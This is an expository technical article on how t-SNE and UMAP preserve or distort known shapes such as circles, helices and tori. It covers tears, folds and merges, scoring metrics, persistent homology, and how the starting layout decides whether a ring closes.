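# Recovering known circles, tori and helices with t-SNE and UMAP

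## The shapes, the two algorithms and three ways to fail

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) are algorithms for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. Each starts from a set of items with hundreds or thousands of coordinates apiece and returns two coordinates per item, arranged so that items close together in the original space mostly land close together on the page. Biologists draw cells this way, and machine learning researchers draw the vectors of numbers inside language models. For language models the drawings raise a question about shape. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that two such models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week on a circle, while *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) finds that ordinary text does not systematically fill the gaps between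 the days. Suppose a researcher maps weekday vectors with t-SNE or UMAP and a ring appears, or fails to appear. What that tells anyone depends on how reliably the two methods keep circles that exist, and how often they draw circles that don't. Made-up data can answer this, because whoever samples points from a circle, a torus or a helix knows the right picture before the algorithm runs.

### Circles, helices and tori

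All three shapes are manifolds, meaning that a small enough piece of each looks like a straight line or a flat sheet. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of the space around it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle fixes a position, but its ambient dimension can be 2 or more. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) puts a circle in 50 dimensions.

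A circle of radius 1 is the set of points

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t), \qquad 0 \le t < 2\pi,$$

and a helix with $m$ turns adds a third coordinate that climbs steadily:

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ ct), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi m.$$

The number $c$ sets how steeply the helix climbs. Two points one full turn apart are $2\pi c$ apart in a straight line, but $2\pi\sqrt{1+c^2}$ apart along the curve. With $c = 0.1$, those distances are 0.63 and 6.3. This tenfold difference makes a tightly wound helix hard for any method that starts by finding nearest neighbours.

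A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, takes two angles:

$$\big((R + r\cos v)\cos u,\ (R + r\cos v)\sin u,\ r\sin v\big), \qquad 0 \le u, v < 2\pi,\quad R > r.$$

Here $R$ is the distance from the center of the ring to the center of the tube, and $r$ is the radius of the tube. This torus is uneven because its outer rim has length $2\pi(R+r)$ and its inner rim only $2\pi(R-r)$. In four dimensions, the points $(\cos u, \sin u, \cos v, \sin v)$ form a torus without that unevenness. An experimenter can place any of these shapes in a higher-dimensional space by multiplying its coordinates by a matrix with orthonormal columns, which gives the shape an arbitrary orientation and preserves all distances on it.

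A map can preserve a shape's topology, its geometry, or both. Topology covers what survives any amount of bending and stretching without cutting or gluing: the number of pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. Damrich and colleagues give the examples of a cup, which has one loop (its handle), and a football, which has one hollow. A circle has one loop. A helix has none, because it is topologically a piece of string. A torus has one hollow and two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube. Geometry covers the rest, such as whether the loop is round and whether distances are in the right proportions. If a map turns a circle into a closed, kidney-shaped loop, it preserves the topology but distorts the geometry. If it turns the circle into a letter C drawn with a compass, the geometry is almost perfect but the topology is wrong because the loop is broken.

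### PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to flatten data. It subtracts the mean, finds the direction along which the data vary most and the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and projects every point onto those two. The projection is linear, so it can't bend the data. A clean circle in fifty dimensions lies in a plane, so PCA returns it exactly, up to a rotation or a flip. For a helix, the result depends on the pitch. Three turns with $c = 0.02$ have a variance of 0.5 in each of the two directions of the circle and about 0.01 along the axis, so PCA shows the helix nearly end-on, and it looks like a closed ring. With $c = 1$, the variance along the axis rises to nearly 30, and PCA shows the helix from the side as a wave with two loose ends, which has the right topology. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), who introduced t-SNE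 in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, count PCA among the linear techniques that focus on keeping dissimilar points far apart. They argue that on a curved manifold it is usually more important to keep very similar points close together, which a linear map typically cannot do.

Laplacian eigenmaps do start from similar points. The method, due to Belkin and Niyogi (2003), in *Laplacian Eigenmaps for Dimensionality Reduction and Data Representation*, uses a neighbour graph, a network that links each data point to its nearest neighbours. Write $v_{ij}$ for the weight of the link between points $i$ and $j$ (zero if there is none) and $y_i$ for the position of point $i$ in the map. The method minimizes

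$$\sum_{ij} v_{ij}\,\|y_i - y_j\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Y^\top D\, Y = I,$$

where the rows of $Y$ are the map positions and $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $D_{ii}$ is the total link weight at point $i$. Without the constraint, the best layout would put everything on one spot. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of the matrix $L = D - V$ (the graph Laplacian, normalized by $D$) with the smallest eigenvalues above zero, which are the patterns that vary most smoothly from neighbour to neighbour. Take twelve points spaced evenly around a circle, each with links to the two beside it. The two smoothest patterns are $\cos(2\pi j/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/12)$, and plotting one against the other gives a regular twelve-sided polygon. An open chain of points fares worse. Its smoothest pattern $a$ runs from one end to the other, but the next is, up to scale, just $2a^2 - 1$, so a straight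 line comes out as an arch.

### t-SNE

t-SNE keeps the pull between neighbours and replaces the constraint with a push between all pairs of points. The first step turns distances into probabilities. Centre a Gaussian bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on data point $x_i$, and draw one of the other points at random, with odds proportional to the height of the curve where each one lies. The chance of drawing $x_j$ is

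$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

Points many widths away get a probability of practically zero, so the later steps of t-SNE have almost no information about long distances in the data.

The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and a binary search finds the $\sigma_i$ that produces it for each point. Perplexity is $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the draw in bits. A draw spread evenly over 30 points has a perplexity of exactly 30, which is why van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. The search returns narrower bell curves where the data are denser. Typical perplexities run from 5 to 50. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, give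 30 as the default in most implementations, and modern implementations treat $p_{j|i}$ as zero beyond the nearest $3 \times 30 = 90$ points.

Perplexity has an upper limit, and it is low for small data sets. Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that once the perplexity reaches $n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of points, the layout with the lowest cost puts every point on the same spot. The same happens when all the points are equidistant from one another and there are too many of them for the map to keep them equidistant. A data set with one vector per month has $n = 12$, so the default perplexity of 30 is far above the limit of 11.

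Two points can have different widths, so $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ generally disagree. t-SNE averages them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

Averaging also ensures that every point's probabilities add up to more than $1/2n$, so even a remote outlier has some influence on the layout.

In the map, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k \ne l} w_{kl}.$$

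This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t", and it falls off far more slowly than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to relieve what they call the crowding problem. Eleven points can be equidistant in ten dimensions, but only three can on a page. A flat map therefore has too little room for all the points that are moderately far from a given point, and the heavy tail lets moderate distances in the data become much larger in the map.

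A circle has no crowding problem because it already fits in two dimensions, but t-SNE still applies the heavy tail. As a result, even when the data are two-dimensional, the original picture generally does not minimize the loss. "Visualizing Data using t-SNE" makes a similar point in a footnote about SNE, the method's predecessor. SNE's bell curves have individual widths in the data but one common width in the map, so the data are no longer a perfect model of themselves. Since t-SNE can't be expected to reproduce exact distances even in the easiest case, topology is the fairer test.

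The cost that t-SNE minimizes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} = \text{const} - \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\log w_{ij} + \log Z.$$

The divergence penalizes a map much more for putting two close data points far apart than for putting two distant ones close together. In the first case, $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small, while the second only wastes some probability on the pair. This comparison applies to single pairs, which matters for circles.

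Gradient descent then moves the points step by step downhill. The gradient for point $i$ has two parts,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j} p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i - y_j) \;-\; 4\sum_{j} q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i - y_j).$$

The first sum pulls $i$ towards its neighbours in the data. The second pushes it away from every other point and depends on the data only through the points' current positions in the map. The pull between two points at map distance $d$ is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)$, which peaks at $d = 1$ and falls to a fifth of the peak at $d = 10$. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe these pulls as long-range forces that can reunite two groups of similar points separated early on. Böhm and colleagues emphasise that the pull fades towards zero as the distance grows. Both descriptions fit the formula. If a circle has split, the pull across the gap weakens as the ends drift further apart, and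 points in between may also be repelling them.

For the first iterations, t-SNE multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which strengthens the pull relative to the push. This is called early exaggeration. It makes neighbours bunch up tightly, leaving empty space through which whole groups can move past each other. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 iterations, while modern implementations use 12 for the first 250.

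Böhm and colleagues tested what happens when the exaggeration stays on to the end. They built a chain of 20 round clouds in 50 dimensions, with 1,000 points in each and a spacing of six standard deviations, so that the neighbour graph had only a few links from one cloud to the next. They started from random positions and left out the early phase, to see the effect of the cost function alone. With the pull multiplied by 30 throughout, t-SNE recovered the chain almost as well as Laplacian eigenmaps did. With a factor of 2 it recovered some stretches of the chain. Standard t-SNE drew 20 separate islands and lost their order. This is a harsh test because the clouds were nearly disconnected, whereas an evenly sampled circle has many more links along its length for the pull to act on. Still, the direction of the effect is clear and agrees with theory, which predicts that as the factor grows without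 limit, the layout shrinks towards a point while its shape approaches that of Laplacian eigenmaps. Stronger exaggeration also reduces local accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, standard t-SNE kept 34% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours, against 12% at a factor of 4 and 6% at a factor of 30.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from category theory and algebraic topology. They also describe the computation, which is much more ordinary. The algorithm builds a weighted neighbour graph, then lays it out using attractive and repulsive forces.

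The graph comes first. The user sets n_neighbors, here written $k$, and UMAP finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every point. The default is 15. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour. The link from $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ at distance $d(x_i, x_j)$ gets the weight

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max\big(0,\ d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i\big)}{\sigma_i}\right), \quad \text{with } \sigma_i \text{ such that } \sum_j v_{j|i} = \log_2 k.$$

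Subtracting $\rho_i$ gives each point's nearest neighbour the full weight of 1, however far away it is, so every point is connected to at least one other. The condition on the sum plays the same role as perplexity in t-SNE. It makes the distance scale larger in sparse regions and smaller in dense ones, as if the data covered the manifold evenly.

Again the two directions can disagree, and UMAP combines them with a union in place of an average:

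$$v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}.$$

If the two weights were the chances that two independent links exist, the combined weight would be the chance that at least one does. A link with weight 1 in one direction and 0 in the other keeps its full weight of 1, where an average would halve it, so a single mistaken link counts for more than it would under averaging.

Both n_neighbors and perplexity control neighbourhood size, but their values are not directly comparable. Perplexity 30 spreads weights that decrease with distance over 90 neighbours, while n_neighbors 15 gives 15 links with a total weight of about 3.9. McInnes and colleagues describe n_neighbors as the scale at which the manifold is treated as roughly flat. Features smaller than a neighbourhood average out, and small values of n_neighbors tend to break the graph into disconnected pieces.

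In the map, UMAP uses a curve with two adjustable constants:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\|y_i - y_j\|^{2b}}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ this is t-SNE's curve. UMAP picks $a$ and $b$ by fitting the curve to a simpler function that stays at 1 up to a distance called min_dist and then decays exponentially. The smaller min_dist is, the more tightly points can pack. McInnes and colleagues call it an essentially aesthetic parameter. For a closed loop of points, it should mainly change how thick and even the line looks.

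The stated objective is a cross-entropy, summed over all pairs:

$$-\sum_{i \ne j}\Big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij} + (1 - v_{ij})\log(1 - w_{ij})\Big] + \text{const}.$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Nearly all pairs are unlinked, so computing every push would take too long. Instead, UMAP picks links at random in proportion to their weights and pulls their ends together. After each pull, it picks a few random points, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them, a step called negative sampling. By default, UMAP computes the starting layout in the manner of Laplacian eigenmaps, which strongly affects the results for circles.

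Sampling saves time, but it also changes the objective. Böhm and colleagues noticed that it leaves out most of the pushes and never makes up for them, and they confirmed this by raising the number of random points per pull, which made the maps swell. When they lowered the strength of each push in proportion, the map did not change at all. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, then worked out the effect in closed form. With $m$ random points per pull, the average weight on the push between $i$ and $j$ is

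$$\frac{(D_{ii} + D_{jj})\,m}{2n} \approx \frac{m\log_2 k}{n}$$

where the stated objective has $1 - v_{ij}$, which is 1 for almost every pair. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) arrives at the same order of reduction. For 1,000 points and default settings the weight comes to about 0.02. It shrinks further as the data set grows, so UMAP's balance of pull and push depends on the sample size even if the user touches nothing. Twelve points with five neighbours each give a weight of about 1, close to the stated objective. A UMAP map of twelve month vectors and one of ten thousand activations are, in this respect, the work of rather different algorithms. McInnes and colleagues themselves advise care below 500 points, because of the sampling and other approximations.

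Because the push is so weak, the loss is lowest when a linked pair has a similarity $w_{ij}$ of nearly 1, whatever the weight of the link. The map therefore reflects only whether two points are linked, not how strongly. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene-activity data from the worm *C. elegans* by inverting the weights, so that each point's furthest neighbour had the strongest link. The map looked much the same, if anything a little more compact.

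They also tested UMAP on a known shape, 1,000 points sampled from a flat ring with some width, already in two dimensions. They used the original positions as the starting layout and ran UMAP for 10,000 rounds. A method that preserved distances would have left the points where they were, but UMAP kept the loop and squeezed the band almost to a thin line. UMAP's published objective does not explain this result. Its value was about 136,000 for the original ring, 70,000 for the squeezed version and 63,000 for a layout with all the points infinitely far apart, so minimizing it should have driven the points apart. The weakened push explains the squeezing. UMAP preserved the topology but not the geometry, so a thin ring in a UMAP map is not good evidence of a thin ring in the data.

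Böhm and colleagues place both methods on a single scale of attraction between points. Across nine data sets, UMAP's maps closely resembled those of t-SNE with the attraction multiplied by about 4. This puts UMAP between standard t-SNE and Laplacian eigenmaps, and suggests that t-SNE will break curves more often, while UMAP will more often squeeze them or make them overlap.

### Tear, fold and merge

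Twelve points on a circle, numbered like a clock, can illustrate all three errors. In a tear, neighbours on the known shape end up far apart in the map. For example, 12 and 1 separate, and the ring opens into a C or a line. In a fold, one stretch of the shape lies over another. If the clock is pressed flat onto the line from 12 to 6, 1 lands on 11, 2 on 10 and 3 on 9, but neighbours stay together. In a merge, separate parts of the shape join. If 3 and 9 fuse, the clock becomes a figure eight, and someone tracing the curve can't tell which way to go at the crossing. On a helix, a merge joins two successive turns. A tight fold and a merge can look alike, and telling them apart often requires the point labels or the neighbour graph.

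In both algorithms, the pull should resist tears because its loss term, $-\sum p_{ij}\log w_{ij}$ in t-SNE and $-\sum v_{ij}\log w_{ij}$ in UMAP, grows when linked points separate. The push should resist folds and merges because its term, $\log Z$ in t-SNE and $-\sum(1 - v_{ij})\log(1 - w_{ij})$ in UMAP, grows when unlinked points overlap and their $w_{ij}$ becomes large.

We can calculate how strongly they resist. With the perplexity set to 2, each hour on the clock divides its probability equally between the two hours beside it, so $p_{ij} = 1/24$ for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. t-SNE's cost function is then a short sum for any layout. The table gives its value for five layouts, each at the size that makes it lowest (for the ring and the line, the limit as the drawing grows).

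| Layout of the twelve points | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|
| Ring | 0.47 |
| Tear: straight line from 1 to 12 | 0.67 |
| Merge: figure eight, with 3 on top of 9 | 1.07 |
| Fold: ring pressed flat from 12 to 6 | 1.20 |
| All twelve on one spot | 1.70 |

The ring has the lowest loss of the five layouts, as it should. The torn ring comes second. Van der Maaten and Hinton note that t-SNE penalises separating close neighbours heavily, but the tear separates only one of the twelve neighbouring pairs, and spreading the points along a straight line offsets part of that penalty. With 1,000 points at the same perplexity, only one link in a thousand would be broken. The loss is a sum over pairs and has no term for loops, so the difference between a closed circle and an open one, which is what matters to a topologist, becomes negligible as the sample grows. Even though the ring has a lower loss, gradient descent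 is not guaranteed to find it. The loss is not convex, and a torn layout can be a local minimum, which is why the starting layout matters so much.

UMAP's stated objective penalizes overlap more strictly than t-SNE's. The penalty for two unlinked points in exactly the same place is infinite in UMAP, because $\log(1 - w_{ij})$ has no lower bound, but finite in t-SNE. Negative sampling removes most of this extra strictness in large samples.

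All of this assumes that the neighbour graph is right. If it has a link between 3 and 9, the pull that should hold the ring together closes it in the middle instead, even though the algorithm is working as designed. Sparse sampling can create such links. On the helix with $c = 0.1$, successive turns are 0.63 apart. With eight points per turn, neighbours along the wire are 0.77 apart, so a point's nearest neighbours are on the turns above and below it, and neither algorithm receives the information that the wire runs the other way.

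Sometimes the near-contact is in the data. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle in 72 steps, so the true shape for every object is a closed loop of viewpoints. t-SNE drew many of them as closed loops. For objects that look alike from the front and the back, it bent the loop until the front and back views lay side by side. This misrepresents the rotation but correctly represents the pixels, which were the algorithm's only input, because the loop in pixel space does come close to touching itself. Similarly, t-SNE drew the four toy cars in the collection as four elongated shapes next to each other, with matching orientations lined up, because different cars seen from the same angle have similar pixels.

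## Measuring whether a shape survived

A map can show a closed ring even when the points lie on it in the wrong order, and a gap in the ring could be a tear or a place where the sample happened to be thin. Comparing dozens of noise levels and settings also produces hundreds of maps, which need to be judged by one standard. People also read too much into these maps. Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026) and found that researchers often use the two methods to judge distances between points or clusters, which neither method preserves well. In 44% of the papers, they found no stated reason for the choice of mapping method.

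### Counting neighbours

The simplest score is neighbour recall, the share of each point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the data that are also among its $k$ nearest in the map, averaged over all points. Böhm and colleagues measured a recall of 34% for t-SNE on MNIST with $k = 15$.

Recall treats every lost neighbour alike, whether it moved one place down the list or a thousand. Two related scores take the size of the move into account. Trustworthiness looks at false neighbours, points that are close in the map but not in the data. To compute it, following *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025), take each false neighbour $j$ of each point $i$ and find its place $r_{ij}$ when the other points are in order of their distance from $i$ in the data. Add up the excesses $r_{ij} - k$ over the whole map and call the total $F$. Then

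$$\text{trustworthiness} = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}}, \qquad F_{\max} = \frac{k\,n\,(2n - 1 - 3k)}{2},$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest total possible as long as $k$ is less than half of $n$. Continuity swaps the roles of data and map, so it looks at true neighbours that the map has moved away. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect map. For loops, Clémot, Digne and Tierny (2025), in *Topological Autoencoders++*, describe the division of labour: a loop that crosses itself lowers trustworthiness, and a broken loop lowers continuity.

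Cutting a loop open lowers neighbour recall, but the drop can be tiny. Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spaced on a circle and $k = 14$, so that each point's neighbours are the seven on either side. If the circle is cut between point 1,000 and point 1 and laid out as a straight line, point 1 loses seven neighbours, point 2 loses six, and so on up to point 7, which loses one. That makes 28 losses, with another 28 at the other end. The other 986 points keep exactly the right neighbours. In total, the cut breaks 56 of 14,000 neighbour relations, so recall is still 99.6% even though the loop is gone.

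Continuity, the score that should detect a tear, is also 0.996, even though point 1,000 was one of the two points nearest to point 1 and is now the farthest from it. Trustworthiness is 0.99998, because the points that replace the lost neighbors are only slightly further along the curve. With 10,000 points and the same $k$, the cut still breaks 56 neighbor relations, but now out of 140,000, so recall rises to 99.96%.

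The second map presses the original circle flat, so that its two halves lie on top of each other, evenly spaced along a line. Recall drops to 46% and trustworthiness to 0.73, since about half of each point's neighbours in the map come from the opposite side of the circle. Continuity is again 0.996 because it is an average over all points, and moving a few points very far in the first map lowers it as much as moving nearly all of them slightly in the second.

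This happens with real maps too. Clémot and colleagues sampled 300 points along the six edges of a tetrahedron, a wire frame with three independent loops. t-SNE and UMAP both broke the loops apart, yet with $k = 10$, both maps had a trustworthiness of 1.00 and a continuity of 0.99. The researchers' own method kept the loops and scored 1.00 on both measures, only 0.01 higher in continuity.

Two recent tests that did not use loops also found little difference in trustworthiness between methods that behaved differently. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 2,000 points over a flat square and mapped them with t-SNE at perplexity 30. The map had clumps and gaps absent from the data, but its trustworthiness was almost the same as that of PCA's exact picture. In *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric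 Projections* (2026), trustworthiness and continuity were nearly the same for methods that differed by more than 80% in how far small disturbances of the data moved the points.

Averaging is part of the trouble. In *Spectral Overlap and a Comparison of Parameter-Free, Dimensionality Reduction Quality Metrics*, Johannemann and Tibshirani (2019) repeat a more useful observation from earlier work, that small changes of rank may come from flattened noise, while very large outward changes mark a tear. When the points come from a known curve, an even more direct check is to visit them in their true order and compare the longest step in the map with the typical one. The ratio is 1 on an intact, evenly spaced ring, but 999 on the straightened circle, where the longest step runs from point 1,000 back to point 1.

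### Distances and angles

Another approach is to compute the correlation between the pairwise distances in the data and those in the map. The straightened circle and the flattened circle both have a low correlation of 0.63, so a low score is a sign that the map has distorted the shape but is little help in identifying how.

It can also be low for a correct map, such as one that unrolls a tightly wound helix into a straight line. For a helix, distances along the curve are the fairer comparison.

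Johannemann and Tibshirani tested seven scores as guides for choosing the settings of t-SNE, UMAP and two other methods. They used five flat data sets of 250 points each, including noisy circles and a trefoil knot, and measured how closely each chosen map matched the original after shifting, rotating and rescaling. This comparison also rewards geometric similarity, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a loop stayed closed. Rank correlation of distances was the best guide on average, but it was among the worst on a sixth data set, made of separate clusters in higher dimensions.

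*A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) also relies on rank correlation. It treats recall, trustworthiness and continuity as biased, so it lists them but does not count them. On one of its data sets, seven clusters joined in a closed loop, the best overall correlation any method reached was 0.729. A clean circle cut open and straightened gets 0.75 on the same measure, so an embedding can have a respectable-looking correlation and no loop at all. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark's data are messier than a clean circle.

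With a known circle, the experimenter also knows the true angle $t_j$ of every point. Let $\theta_j$ be the angle of the same point in the map, measured around the map's centre. Their agreement is

$$R = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,i(\theta_j - t_j)}\right|,$$

taking the larger of the values for the map and its mirror image. $R$ is 1 if the two sets of angles differ only by a rotation or a flip, which also rules out a ring with its points in the wrong order. The straightened circle scores 0.64. The weakness of $R$ is that it ignores how far points are from the centre. Pinch a ring at the waist until it becomes two equal rings touching at one point, and every angle can still be exactly right.

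### Persistent homology

Persistent homology detects loops directly, which none of these scores does. For a given distance $\tau$, it links every two points that are at most $\tau$ apart and fills in the triangle wherever three points are all linked to each other. As $\tau$ grows from zero, it records when each hole appears and when it vanishes.

For 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the links close into a loop at $\tau \approx 0.006$. The loop lasts until triangles cover the middle. The smallest triangle that has its corners on the circle and contains the centre is equilateral, with sides of length $\sqrt{3}$, so the loop vanishes at $\tau \approx 1.73$. The loop's persistence is the difference between the two values, here about 1.73.

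Noise adds accidental loops. Damrich and colleagues illustrate this with ten noisy points around a circle in the plane. A small accidental loop appears early among a few of the points and soon fills in. The true loop appears later and lasts much longer. With more noise, the true loop disappears sooner because stray points in the middle let the triangles close over the hole.

To turn such a list of holes into one number, Damrich and colleagues sort them by persistence, $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and define a hole detection score for a shape with $m$ true holes:

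$$s_m = \frac{p_m - p_{m+1}}{p_m}.$$

Suppose a map of a circle has loops with persistence 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then $s_1 = (1.5 - 0.3)/1.5 = 0.8$, so one loop stands out. If the original shape had two loops instead, the score would be $s_2 = (0.3 - 0.2)/0.3 = 0.33$. Damrich and colleagues also set the score to zero when every hole disappears before $\tau$ reaches 1.25 times the value at which that hole appeared. Without that rule, a single short-lived hole could score 1 because there would be no other hole to compare it with.

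They considered finding the widest gap in the list and counting the holes above it. By this rule, one of the methods they tested got the right count in nine out of ten trials on a very noisy circle, but all nine lists looked like noise, and in eight the "loop" was clearly accidental. $s_m$ is less prone to this error because it depends on the size of the gap.

The straightened circle has no loop, so its score is 0, and persistent homology succeeds where recall failed. Bending the line back into a C with a gap of 0.2 between its ends produces a loop that appears at $\tau = 0.2$, when the ends link up, and vanishes at 1.73 as before. There is no second loop, so $s_1 = 1$, the same as for a perfect ring. The gap could grow to 1.39, nearly a quarter of the way round, before the 1.25 rule reduced the score to 0. At any scale coarser than the gap, the C is a ring. But the 0.2 gap is 33 times as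 wide as the typical step, all 56 neighbour relations across it are broken, and a viewer would see a tear.

Persistent homology also doesn't take into account which points make up a loop. Clémot and colleagues included a method that directly minimizes the difference between the lists of loops in the data and the map. On a twisted ellipse, it matched the lists almost perfectly by arranging other points into a loop of the right size, even though the original loop crosses itself in the map. The difference between lists also depends on the size of the map. Isomap, which uses distances along the neighbour graph, drew the twisted ellipse as an almost perfect circle but got a difference of 19, while PCA, which did not keep the loop intact, got 1.1. The evaluation in *CHARM* (2026) deals with this by first rescaling the data and the map to a common size. $s_m$ is a ratio, so it doesn't need rescaling.

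### The benchmark of Damrich, Berens and Kobak

Damrich and colleagues used $s_m$ in the most systematic test of known shapes among the works discussed here. They sampled 1,000 points from each of five shapes:

- a circle of radius 1, with even spacing;
- two linked circles of radius 1 with 500 points each, each passing through the other's centre;
- "eyeglasses", a single closed loop made of two large arcs of radius 1 and two straight bars only 0.7 apart, so that it almost pinches into a figure eight;
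- a sphere of radius 1;
- a torus with $R = 2$ and $r = 1$, with points spread evenly over the surface area.

They placed each shape at a random orientation in a space of 2 to 50 dimensions, then added Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.35. For the eyeglasses they stopped at 0.15, where noise in the plane already closes the gap between the bars. In 50 dimensions, noise at $\sigma = 0.35$ moves a typical point by about $0.35\sqrt{50} \approx 2.5$, more than the diameter of the circle.

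They drew three random samples for each condition and computed persistent homology using many different distances between points, including distances in two-dimensional t-SNE and UMAP maps. They tried perplexities of 8, 30 and 333 for t-SNE, and n_neighbors values of 15, 100 and 999 for UMAP. The UMAP runs used a PCA starting layout, a min_dist of 0.1 and 750 rounds of optimization. At the largest settings, both methods use all the other points in the data set as neighbours, since t-SNE uses three times as many neighbours as its perplexity.

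The benchmark's design favours the maps in two ways. For each shape, the main results show only the setting that did best across all noise levels, and someone with real data cannot know which setting that is. Under the score $s_m$, a ring with a modest gap also counts as a success. The published scores are therefore good evidence about whether loops vanished or were obscured by false ones, but weaker evidence about whether they tore.

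The table compares scores for four damaged maps of the 1,000-point circle, with $k = 14$. An intact ring would score 1 in every row. The last row is the longest step between true neighbours divided by the typical step, so a large number is bad in that row.

| Score | Tear: cut and straightened | Tear: C with a gap of 0.2 | Fold: pressed flat | Merge: pinched into two equal rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
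| Neighbour recall | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.46 | about 0.97 |
| Trustworthiness | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |
| Continuity | 0.996 | above 0.999 | 0.996 | above 0.999 |
| Distance correlation | 0.63 | above 0.99 | 0.63 | about 0.8 |
| Angle agreement $R$ | 0.64 | above 0.99 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Hole detection $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest step | 999 | 33 | 1 | 1 |

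## How the starting layout decides whether a circle closes

t-SNE and UMAP can both ruin a clean circle with every other setting at its default if the points start in random positions. Kobak and Linderman, in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), sampled 7,000 points from a circle and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one thousandth of the radius. They ran each method twice and changed only the starting layout. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot, and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. With a PCA start, t-SNE drew a circle. So did UMAP when it started from Laplacian eigenmaps.

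The data don't explain the knot, because this circle is among the easiest known shapes to recover. PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps each recover it on their own, so the two good starts were the same circle at different sizes. The noise is about as large as the average spacing between points (0.0009 of the radius), which means it can shuffle immediate neighbours but can't bring distant parts of the circle together. Kobak and Linderman show one map per condition, so how often a random start fails is an open question.

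The circle was part of the evidence in a dispute about cell biology. Becht and colleagues had argued in 2019 that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman replied that the difference arose only because the t-SNE programs had started from a random layout and the UMAP program from Laplacian eigenmaps. On the dispute's three cell data sets, distances in the map correlated with distances in the data at 0.14 to 0.41 when either method started at random, and at 0.28 to 0.70 when either started from a good layout.

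### Why a tangle stays tangled

t-SNE and UMAP attract each point only to others a short way along the circle. At the default perplexity, t-SNE uses 90 neighbours per point, which on a circle of 7,000 points extend 2.3 degrees to either side. UMAP's 15 neighbours extend about 0.4 degrees. Neither cost function has a term that pulls a point towards its correct position relative to the far side of the circle, so opposite sides are connected only through a long chain of neighbouring points.

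From a random start, the pull first gathers neighbours into short arcs and then joins these into longer ones. Some of the arcs cross. The simplest result is a figure eight, which is hard to turn into a ring in two dimensions. In three dimensions, one lobe could flip over, but in two its upper and lower halves would first have to lie on the same line, which the push resists. Shrinking the lobe to nothing would crowd its points together, which the push also resists. Cutting a strand and rejoining it on the other side of the crossing would stretch links, which the pull resists. The twelve-point clock gives a rough idea of the barrier: the loss was 0.47 for the ring, 1.07 for the figure eight and 1.20 for the ring pressed flat. Gradient descent only moves towards lower loss, so it can stay in the figure eight although a much better layout exists.

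This can also happen to a shape without a loop. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, ran t-SNE with default settings on a straight line in three-dimensional space. The points contracted during early exaggeration, and the random start then left them in what Linderman and Steinerberger call a topological interlocking, which further iterations could not undo. They also got knots when they ran t-SNE on the Swiss roll, a rolled-up flat sheet.

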